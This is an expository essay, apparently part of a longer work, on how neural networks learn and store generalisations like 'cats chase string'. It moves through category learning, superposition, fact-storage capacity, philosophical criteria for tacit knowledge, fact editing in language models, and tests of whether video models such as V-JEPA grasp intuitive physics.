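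This order of learning produces temporary mistakes. Before the network separates cats from dogs, it predicts an average of the two for either animal. In the example above, its prediction that the dog chases string rises from nearly 0 to about 0.38 and then falls back to 0, although no training example showed a dog doing so. Saxe and colleagues give the similar example of a salmon that can fly, and compare it with children who say that worms have bones. A network without a hidden layer never makes these temporary mistakes.

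The theory also implies that a network can learn a category only if the category is coherent enough, meaning that many of its items share many properties that are uncommon elsewhere. Saxe and colleagues calculate that in a noisy world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a network can pick out a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties. The network must identify the items and the relevant properties at the same time, since neither are labelled. Cats probably meet this condition easily, but things that are red and cannot swim probably don't.

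It is less clear how much of this carries over to real networks. Saxe and colleagues point out that an earlier simulation with a nonlinear network went through the same stages, separating animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. They also list things their linear network can't do, such as take context into account or assign items to roles in an event. The theory therefore better explains how a network could link cats with chasing string than how one could represent who is chasing what.

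Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found a similar structure in networks trained on text. They studied words from small family trees of concepts, such as organism, animal and bird. They compared the lists of numbers that represent these words in word2vec, an early method for representing words, and in Google's language model Gemma 2B. In both, the main directions of variation tended to separate broad branches first and finer ones later, and they followed this order far more closely than when the researchers shuffled the words. The researchers could predict this pattern from the fact that words close together in such a tree appear near each other more often in text. A tree-like arrangement inside a network is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for handling categories. The result concerns the finished networks,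 so it doesn't show that Gemma learned the broad distinctions earlier.

### From cats to unseen kittens

A network with hidden layers can generalize from the cats in its training data to a new kitten because similar inputs produce similar hidden activations, and the same weights from the hidden layer to the output apply to all of them. A network that stored each cat separately would have no basis for classifying the kitten.

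Saxe and colleagues analyze a network that learns that a pine has a new property by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. How strongly the network extends the property to another item depends on how much the two items' hidden activations point in the same direction, relative to the size of the pine's activations. Suppose the network in the cat and dog example learns that the cat likes boxes. If it has not yet separated cats from dogs, it applies this fact to the dog at full strength. By the end of training, it applies the fact to the dog at a strength of 0.37 and to the oak at 0.14. Children also extend new facts to fewer kinds of things as they grow up.

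In this model, a kitten would be a new item with its own input unit, and the network would have to learn something about it before it could place it near the cats. A network trained on video has less to learn because its lower layers already respond to the kitten's fur, pointed ears and way of crouching. The kitten therefore produces hidden activations close to those for cats, and the network can predict a chase without any new learning. If the network has seen only older kittens, this prediction can be wrong for one a few days old, which has its eyes closed and chases nothing.

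The hidden layer works like a space in which nearby items share predicted properties. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks build such a space even for arbitrary facts. The distances between items matter more than the individual units. According to Saxe and colleagues, two networks that start from different small random weights and learn the same material end up with different activity in each unit but nearly identical similarities between items. Finding a unit that responds to cats in one network is therefore no reason to expect a matching unit in the other.

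### Many features in the same units

In a distributed representation, each feature is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many features. Some researchers propose that networks also represent more features than they have units, which they call superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition for a layer with n units as representing many more than n features, each as a direction in the space of activations.

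Two units can distinguish three features, as long as only one is present at a time. For example, let the activations (1, 0) stand for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a piano and (−0.5, −0.87) for a traffic light, so that the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To detect a cat, the next layer multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then adds the results. It detects the other two in the same way, using their own directions as the multipliers. When only a cat is present, the result for the cat is 1 and the results for the other two are −0.5, which the next layer can treat as zero.

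When a cat is on a piano, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and interference reduces both the cat reading and the piano reading to about 0.5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that networks can limit interference by superposing features that rarely occur together. Cats and pianos are therefore good candidates for sharing units, but cats and string are not, because the forecast matters most in clips that contain both.

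Small networks certainly use superposition, since researchers have built examples in which they can check every direction. For large language models the evidence is less direct. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and methods that search for directions find features that are easier to interpret, some of which affect the model's behaviour when researchers change them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which reviews this evidence, still calls superposition a hypothesis for such models. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in a toy model with many overlapping features, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. The language models tested in the paper fit this prediction, though something other than superposition could perhaps produce the same curve. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) spreads a fixed number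 of weights over more units to reduce interference and improve performance.

If the hypothesis is right, a network's knowledge about cats and string shares units and weights with its knowledge about unrelated things. The single logistic unit is misleading here because all four of its numbers are about chasing string.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

A network can store only a limited number of facts, however it arranges them. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves this by counting. A network with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings. There are V^K ways to assign one of V values to each of K names, and a network that can store any of these assignments needs a different setting for each. So bW must be at least K log₂ V. For example, storing which of eight toys each of 1,000 cats likes best takes 3,000 bits, or at least 188 parameters of 16 bits. The proof does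 not show whether training can come close to this limit.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information language models store in their parameters. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, which together amount to 47.6 bits per person. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on short biographies of these people, then used the errors on the names and details alone to calculate how many bits the models had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, one person's details take up the equivalent of 24 parameters.

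Rounding the models' trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce their capacity to store facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Useless text in the training data reduced capacity more. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful text raised this to half.

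Morris and colleagues got a higher figure with random strings, which contain no pattern. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. As the researchers added more data, the number of bits each model stored rose and then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. Song and Ye measured just 0.785 bits per parameter in small networks that had to memorise random answers. Such differences are to be expected because the experiments used different material, training schedules and ways of counting, and imperfect training can only make a network's capacity look smaller than it is.

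In the newest measurement, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that could memorise a given set of random facts perfectly. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Counting all the parameters, they got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets of facts, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The result is much higher if the count leaves out the table in which the network keeps a list of numbers for each name. For 49,920 facts, the network needed only 4,617 parameters outside the table, or about 150 bits per parameter, but the table made up 99% of all the parameters at that size.

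A low measurement of bits per parameter doesn't always mean that the facts are gone. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models whose weights could mostly take only three values, and at 50 million parameters the measured capacity ended up at 6% of an ordinary model's. When they examined models half that size, they traced the drop to a single detail, the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. The models' predictions of the month had become confident and wrong, while their other predictions were unchanged. As with a forecast of 0.99 for a cat that chases string 80% of the time, cross-entropy penalizes misplaced confidence so heavily that one bad forecast can cancel the credit for many good ones.

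In language models trained on ordinary text, capacity for facts also seems to depend mainly on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 models of known size up to 1,400 questions, many about obscure facts, such as the year a minor institution opened. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, and the fit was close enough to estimate a model's unknown size to within a factor of about three. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a founding year can't be derived from anything else, so a model has to use some of its capacity to store it.

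"Cats chase string" is a different kind of fact because it summarises many episodes, so a network can save room by storing it once. In a simpler case, Basareh and colleagues found that a narrower network could memorise the same number of facts when some followed from others, as "B is A's sibling" follows from "A is B's sibling". This advantage appeared only when they tuned the training carefully, so a network doesn't automatically find every regularity that would save space.

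Networks might generalise because they run out of room to memorise. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until they were full, and only then began to rely more on general patterns. They mention a theory that a full network has to share information between examples. Song and Ye's results suggest that limited room can't be the whole explanation. They trained small transformers on arithmetic with remainders, and some learned the general method straight away even though they had ample room to memorise the examples. A delay appeared only in larger networks, at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster than finding the method. Generalisation therefore seems to depend on which solution a network reaches first as well as how much it can hold. This fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which networks learn strong patterns in the data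 fastest.

### What the numbers and the sentence each leave out

The logistic unit's four numbers contain some of the details that "cats chase string" leaves out. They give a 0.80 chance of a chase when the string moves and a 0.10 chance when it is still, and they include a comparison with dogs. Language can express these details too, since four longer sentences could state the whole table.

The numbers contain no explicit statement about cats. To derive one, somebody has to run the unit on the four cases, compare the results, and decide whether they justify the general statement. Tessler and Goodman's formula from the previous section is one way to decide. If cats and dogs were the only animals, the average chance of a chase with a moving string would be 0.425, and the odds that people would accept the sentence would be about 5 to 1 for cats and 1 to 200 for dogs. The unit doesn't make this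 calculation because its task only requires a forecast for the current clip.

A sentence is also a separate item, so the child can quote, doubt, or reject it without changing her mind about anything else. The unit has no number that corresponds to the sentence in this way. Lowering the "cat" weight by 1 reduces the forecast for a moving string from 0.80 to 0.60, but it also reduces the forecast for a still string from 0.10 to 0.04. Lowering the "both" weight would not change the forecast for a still string, but only because this unit happens to have an input for exactly that combination. In a large network with shared units, editing one stored fact without disturbing others is a research problem.

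## When stored numbers count as having a rule

The logistic unit's forecasts fit the rule that cats chase string. Since every cat is either young or older, they fit equally well with a pair of narrower rules, that young cats chase string and that older cats do. The forecasts alone can't show whether the unit has the single rule, the pair, or no rule at all.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

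The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, raised this problem about grammar. He imagined two systems of rules that allow exactly the same English sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit all the boys' speech, because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it, so neither system guides native speakers.

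Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow one particular system, although they can't state it. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose a sentence has parts A, B and C. One grammar groups A with B, another groups B with C, and both allow the same sentences. Asking native speakers which grouping is real doesn't help, because we don't yet know what the question means. Quine allowed that there could be an answer, but insisted that it connect with something observable, such as which rewordings or inferences speakers accept.

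Rules are easier to tell apart when they disagree about some case. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It might fit the rule that pointy ears mean a cat or the rule that slitted pupils do, and its label for a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which. If a person's hand held the string in every clip used to train a network, a clip of a string tied to a toy train would test whether the network responds to the string or the hand. But no clip could distinguish the rule for all cats from the pair of rules for young and older cats, because they agree about every cat.

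Budding takes three grades of having a rule from the philosopher Martin Davies. The weakest is conformity, which Quine called fitting: the system behaves as the rule describes, whatever the cause. The strongest is explicit representation, in which the system stores a statement of the rule, retrieves it and applies it. A question-answering program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database represents that statement explicitly. The middle grade is tacit knowledge, in which the system stores no statement of the rule but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and produces the behaviour the rule describes. Quine doubted that anyone had made sense of this grade.

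### The chess program that brought its queen out early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986) quotes the story in *Inexplicit Information* and explains how a program could come to play this way.

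The program might move its queen early because it evaluates its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early in a game, it will reach the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might respond in a way that leaves the queen as the only piece able to protect the knights. In that case, Cummins argues, it is misleading to say that the program thinks anything about early queen moves. A robot vacuum cleaner that trails a loose cord could likewise draw cats out from under sofas every day without holding any information about cats.

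In Cummins's view, even a program with the line "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" would not believe that it should deploy the queen early. It would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch". He counts a state as a belief only if it is a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, and it uses those representations to choose its moves.

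By this standard, a trained network's weights are closer to instructions than to beliefs, because the network computes with them but does not normally look them up and reason from them. Cummins would therefore probably object to the word "knowledge" in "tacit knowledge", and Budding acknowledges that the word is controversial. She keeps it because Davies and others use it, and is mainly interested in whether the inner structure explains the behaviour. That structure matters in Dennett's story because each version of the chess program needs a different repair, even though an opponent might not notice the difference.

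### Davies's conditions and the memorising network

Davies sets three conditions for tacit knowledge. One of them, semantic description, requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something. In a network that forecasts chases, an input can stand for a cat with a moving string and an output for a likely chase. This description also picks out a pattern, because every scene with a cat and a moving string leads to the same forecast.

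Causal systematicity, the main condition, requires a single mechanism inside the system, which Davies calls a causal common factor, to produce the forecast in all of these scenes. Syntactic structure requires the inputs themselves to share a physical feature that makes the system process them alike, such as one unit that is active whenever a cat and a moving string are in view. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here.

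A small invented world of ten cats and ten rooms illustrates these conditions. It has 100 possible scenes, each with one cat, one room and a moving string. Training has shown every scene many times, and 80% of the showings ended in a chase. One network is the logistic unit from the previous section, whose "both" input is 1 in all 100 scenes. The other network memorises the scenes, using the same bias of −3.89 and a separate input for each scene, each with a weight of 5.28. The total in any scene is −3.89 + 5.28 = 1.39, so both networks give a chase a probability of 0.80 in every scene.

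A new cat would separate the networks, because the memorising one would have only its bias to go on and would forecast 0.02. In this world there are no new scenes, so behaviour can't separate the two. An intervention can:

- If we set the logistic unit's "both" weight to zero, its total falls to −1.25 and its forecast drops from 0.80 to 0.22 in all 100 scenes. Its forecasts for dogs and for still strings don't change.
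- If we set one of the memorising network's 100 weights to zero, its forecast drops to 0.02 in that scene and stays at 0.80 in the other 99.

The logistic unit meets all three conditions, so it has tacit knowledge that cats chase moving string. The memorising network meets only the semantic description condition, so it merely conforms to the rule. Changing its bias would alter all 100 forecasts, but also the forecasts for everything else, so the bias is not a mechanism specific to this pattern.

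The same method distinguishes the rule for all cats from the pair of rules for young and older cats. If a change removes the forecast for young cats but not for older ones, the network has at least partly separate mechanisms. This seems a reasonable answer to Quine, who himself described guiding as cause and effect. It drops his requirement that whoever follows a rule must be able to state it, but it supplies the observable difference he asked for.

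Many networks probably fall between these two extremes. Suppose a third network has one input for each room, and each input is used for all ten cats. Removing a weight would change ten forecasts. This network has tacit knowledge of ten narrow rules, such as "cats chase string in the kitchen", but not of the general one. So whether a network has a common mechanism depends on which cases the mechanism is supposed to cover.

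Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks are often like this, with their competence spread over fragments that are each reliable within a limited area. Following Dennett, he counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the cases and predicts them better than chance. A network that only memorises hasn't compressed anything, so it has no understanding in his sense. In the invented world, one weight, ten weights and 100 weights do the same job. Freeborn also cites experiments in which large networks learned random labels perfectly, although the same kind of network generalised well when the labels followed a real pattern.

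### Can nearby patterns replace identical symbols?

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations don't meet the condition of syntactic structure. A conventional program uses the same symbol for "coffee" wherever it occurs, but in such a network the pattern of activation for "coffee" varies with context, so it differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If these patterns have no property in common, Davies argued, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will process them, and the network can't be causally systematic.

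Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. She argues that this similarity lets a model detect related inputs and send them through the same processing, even though no two vectors are identical. Similar vectors would then serve the purpose for which Davies wanted a shared symbol.

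A small example supports her. Suppose two views of a cat produce the activations (0.9, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.4), and a piano produces (0.1, 0.9). If a unit in the next layer takes only the first activation as input and responds when it is above 0.5, it will respond to both cats through the same weights and won't respond to the piano. The two cat patterns have no number in common, but both have a first activation above 0.5. This is a physical property with definite effects, so a distributed network might even meet Davies's original condition, if he would accept a range of values as a shared property.

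Davies's example of coffee is also less of a problem for language models than it looks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes how a GPT model starts with the same vector for every occurrence of a word and adds a second vector for its position. Context changes the pattern only in later layers. This shared starting vector doesn't help with "cat" and "tabby", or with video, where no two views of a cat start out the same.

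But a network may process similar vectors differently. "Cat" and "dog" have similar vectors because they often occur in similar contexts, yet a network that handled them alike would be wrong about which one plays with string. Freeborn explains that a common type of network divides the space of possible inputs into many regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so two nearby patterns can be processed by different formulas. Budding's reply therefore shows that distributed networks can have tacit knowledge, but not that any particular network does. She accepts that it is hard to confirm whether similar inputs follow identical pathways, and cites experiments that edit facts in language models as evidence.

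### Editing a fact in a language model

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Each layer of a GPT model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the vector at each word separately. They located the important activations with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

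1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers record all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. It reads the same words with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers that probability.
3. It reads the noisy version again, but the researchers restore one internal state to its value from the normal run. The more the probability recovers, the more that state matters.

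They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last part of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored the two parts of a layer separately at that position, the feed-forward part recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers work as a memory, in which a pattern for the subject (the key) brings up a pattern for its properties (the value).

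To test this, they changed the memory directly. If W is a table of weights that turns a key k into a value Wk, they wanted a new table that gives a chosen value v* for the key k* and otherwise changes as little as possible. In the simplest case, where the stored keys are unrelated to one another and equally common, the solution is

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying this by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's overlap with k*, much as Saxe and colleagues' network extended a new fact to similar items. An edit to what cats chase would therefore also apply to kittens if the two keys were similar. The full method, ROME, uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit such side effects.

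On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. This figure alone is weak evidence about storage, because ordinary further training of a single layer reached 99.6%. Budding gives more weight to the fact that the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged, as we would expect from changing a shared mechanism. A later method, MEMIT, could edit up to 10,000 facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the tracing step for prompts made up of a subject and a verb, where the answer is the object, as in "cats chase" followed by "string".

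Later work undermined the idea that tracing had found where a fact is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Many of the facts appeared to be in layers outside the range that the editing methods change. ROME's edits still achieved, on average, 99% of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing had placed there.

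The best explanation may be that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it, since later layers use whatever the edited layer adds. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues' results fit that conjecture, but they also mean that a successful edit in one layer is not evidence that the original fact was there. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), causal tracing favoured the first layer over the second in a two-layer toy model, so the usual pattern of tracing results does not require a large model with a special storage area.

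Tacit knowledge doesn't require a fact to be in one layer. Budding suggests that a common mechanism might span several layers, or that layers might duplicate one another's work. A more serious problem for her argument is that the paraphrases in Hase and colleagues' tests always keep the exact wording of the subject. The tests show that a model treats "Space Needle" the same way in different sentences, but not that it would treat another description of the building that way. An edit about cats would also have to affect sentences about "kittens" and "the tabby next door". An edit also installs a new association, so its effect on many sentences is only indirect evidence that the old association affected many sentences.

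Budding seems right to call the evidence preliminary. The experiments show that language models can have something like a common mechanism for a particular subject, but they don't establish one for a generalisation such as "cats chase string". A more demanding test is whether a new fact also changes what the model infers from it. Researchers have since studied this in models that learned facts from training documents.

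### When a network has and uses a world model

Li and colleagues give criteria for a related question, whether a network contains and uses a model of the state of the world. Like Davies, they don't think correct behaviour is enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

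Suppose a video network forecasts chases, and we suspect that it represents the string's speed. The basic criterion is that a simple function, usually a weighted sum, can recover the speed from the network's internal activations. Researchers have trained such functions, called probes, to look for physical quantities in video models. The function must be simple because a complicated one could calculate the speed even from activations that were little more than a copy of the pixels.

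Philosophers faced a similar difficulty in deciding what makes a physical system count as running a computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), early answers required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, under which changes in one matched changes in the other. Many philosophers came to think this was too weak because of "triviality" arguments. David Chalmers responded by also requiring that the system have suitable parts whose causal relations match those in the computation.

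Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could read the same quantity directly from the input. The logistic unit fails this condition because its input already encodes whether the string is moving. A language model can fail less obviously. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding such a map in the model doesn't show that the model learned it in this sense. One check is to replace the network's early layers with a random function. If a probe can read the quantity just as well from the result, training contributed little to the probe's success.

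A world model is "emergent" if no simple function could read it from the output either. If we had trained the network to report the string's speed, finding the speed inside it would not be surprising. A world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. The paper's example is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. To test the cat network, we would raise the string's speed as encoded in the activations and check whether the forecast changes as it does when the string really moves faster.

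These criteria differ from Davies's conditions. His common mechanism need not contain anything a person could interpret, so a network might have one mechanism for all cats and string from which the string's speed can't be read. Another network might represent the string's speed and use it, but have separate mechanisms for young and older cats in later layers. It would have a world model of the string without tacit knowledge of the general rule about cats.

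Li and colleagues expect real networks to meet the criteria only approximately. For example, a network that learned the board game Othello represented the state of the board but also relied on brittle shortcuts. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input. A network might track the string well in living rooms but lose it in long grass. They suspect that general-purpose systems have no world models more general than these.

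## What networks trained on video learn about objects

A network that tracks a string across a video might still not predict that the string continues to exist after it slides behind a cushion. Tests of video networks mostly concern predictions of this kind, and they use balls and blocks instead of cats. These tests are easy to score because a vanishing ball always violates physics, whereas a cat can ignore a string without breaking any rule. They also bear directly on whether sensory statistics alone can yield a rule, because nobody gives these networks the sentence "objects don't vanish".

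### Prediction error as surprise

Meta's V-JEPA is the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model described in the first section, and it also learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe one round of training:

1. Take a clip of 16 frames, about three seconds long, and cut it into small blocks.
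2. Hide several large regions of the picture for the whole clip.
3. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
4. A second network, the predictor, uses those lists to predict the lists for the hidden blocks.
5. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full clip and produces the actual lists.
6. Add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual numbers, and adjust the encoder and predictor to reduce this error.

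The copy changes slowly because training could otherwise adjust both sides of the comparison freely and bring the error to zero by giving every block the same list.

To test the trained network, researchers show it the opening frames of a video and have it predict the lists for the frames that follow. They call the error "surprise", although it is only the distance between the predicted and actual lists. Suppose the network predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) for the moment when a ball should roll out from behind a screen. If the ball appears and the actual list is (0.7, 0.2, 0.5), the differences add up to a surprise of 0.2. If the ball is gone and the list is (0.1, 0.6, 0.5), the surprise is 1.2. The researchers average the surprise over the whole video, then do the same for a matching video in which nothing impossible happens. The network passes if the impossible video has the higher average.

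The method comes from developmental psychology, where researchers show infants a possible and an impossible event and measure how long the infants look at each.

### The first results

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. IntPhys contains simulated scenes in which an object might vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another. GRASP is also simulated, and adds properties such as gravity, support and collision. InfLevel-lab consists of real footage. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing would give 50%.

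Garrido and colleagues asked two models trained mainly on text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which video was impossible, and both did little better than networks with random weights. VideoMAEv2, a video network that predicts hidden pixels, also did little better. The researchers conclude that predicting summaries instead of pixels is what matters. In later figures, Cosmos, a model built to generate video, scored 85% on IntPhys, which complicates that conclusion.

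A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials, repeated many times, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. The masks used in training hid regions of the picture rather than later frames, so the model was not trained to predict the future. Masking the end of each clip as well lowered the scores slightly. The model's ability to predict that a hidden ball will reappear seems to be a by-product of learning to fill in hidden parts of the picture.

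On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) and collision. On InfLevel-lab it failed on gravity and solidity, but this is weak evidence about physics. Those tests begin with a separate clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA's memory is too short to retain it. The GRASP failures on solidity and collision are more informative. V-JEPA had learned a good deal about what happens to a single object and much less about how objects interact, perhaps because collisions are rare in its training videos.

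The GRASP score also depends on the test settings. For each property, the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave the best result, although they report that V-JEPA still beat chance with one fixed setting. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used two opening frames for every GRASP test, and the original V-JEPA scored only 50.7%. A version trained further on video and physical measurements over time scored 57.8%.

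Some psychologists believe that infants have innate systems for reasoning about objects, known as core knowledge. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA's success shows a network doesn't need them. This seems right for the three properties in IntPhys, though it doesn't explain how infants come to have the same expectations.

### Harder scenes and infants' videos

Some of the same researchers then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), in which each scene has four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick across it. If the ball rolls straight on, the video is possible without the brick and impossible with it. If the ball changes course, the reverse is true. A network therefore can't pass just by treating bricks or sudden turns as unlikely, because whether a video is possible depends on the combination of the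 two. The scenes also have realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |

These are each model's best results across a range of settings. People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2, even though they had the harder task of judging one video at a time. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is a large part of the problem, because the models process only a few seconds of video at once. If so, a network that has learned that hidden objects persist might still score low because it loses track of them.

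Another explanation is that internet video is the wrong training material, because infants learn about objects from a view that moves with their own head, in a few familiar rooms. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for V-JEPA 2, which was trained on over a million hours of video, and 54% for the version trained on 128 hours of tutorials.

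This result counts against the idea that a child's view is enough for this kind of network. It doesn't show which videos are better to learn from, because every model scored close to chance and differences of a few points mean little. Su and colleagues also point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, and that the recordings leave out the child's own movements. For example, a child who drops a spoon knows that she let go of it, which isn't recorded in a video of the spoon falling.

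### What else raises the error

All of these scores rest on the assumption that a higher prediction error means a broken expectation about physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this assumption with V-JEPA 2 and a simulated falling ball. The ball fell toward either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only with the gap.

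V-JEPA 2's error was higher on average when the ball stopped, both over the gap and on the platform. This was right over the gap, where the ball should fall, but wrong on the platform, which should hold it. The network seems to have predicted that a falling ball would keep falling, whatever was underneath. A network that always predicts falling could pass many tests by luck. V-JEPA scored 98% on GRASP's support videos, and if the impossible videos there show objects that stay up after losing their support, such a network would pass them too.

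Hristov and colleagues found other problems with the measure. Repeating a single frame often gave a higher error than the original video, even though nothing moved, and shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered the error. A single cut-off for "impossible" wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos of the falling ball. Comparing matched pairs removes some of these influences, but the measure still gave the wrong answer in the platform experiment, which used matched pairs.

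A model can also pick the right video because of prediction error away from the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, trained a V-JEPA model on another collection of infants' videos. They marked the part of each test video where the violation becomes visible, and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. Early in training, the two measures led to different answers on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was right by the whole-picture error, but its error at the violation was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one.

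### Inside the network

A physics engine, the program that moves objects in video games, stores a few variables for each object, such as its position and velocity. It uses the same variables for every prediction, such as whether a ball will hit a wall or how soon it will stop. Some cognitive scientists think people have something similar in their heads. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for such variables in V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAEv2 model.

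Probes trained on each layer to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos scored near chance in the early layers of V-JEPA 2. In all three model sizes tested, their scores rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output. VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise, although its own prediction error hardly distinguishes possible from impossible events. So a network can carry information about plausibility that its predictions barely reflect.

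In videos of a single rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the network's earliest layers, but its direction of motion only from about a third of the way in. The network represented direction across many units rather than as one number or a pair of velocities. Different units responded most to different directions, and together they covered the full circle, much as cells in the visual cortex of monkeys do.

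To count the dimensions a network uses to represent direction of motion, researchers trained a probe, removed the pattern it had found, and trained another on what was left. They could do this 40 to 50 times before the probes failed, and up to 80 times near the output. Altering the network's activations also suggested that direction takes up many dimensions. When the researchers altered the activations along one probe's pattern, the direction they read back out was still more than 80 degrees from the target, but it came within half a degree when they altered all the patterns together. This shows how the network represents direction, but not that its forecasts would change to match, because the researchers measured the effect with probes.

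Direction and plausibility became readable at the same depth in the network but occupied almost separate sets of dimensions. Only 7% to 13% of the pattern for plausibility overlapped with the pattern for direction, about as much as one would expect by chance. The shared depth is therefore weak evidence that the network works out direction and then uses it to judge whether an event is possible.

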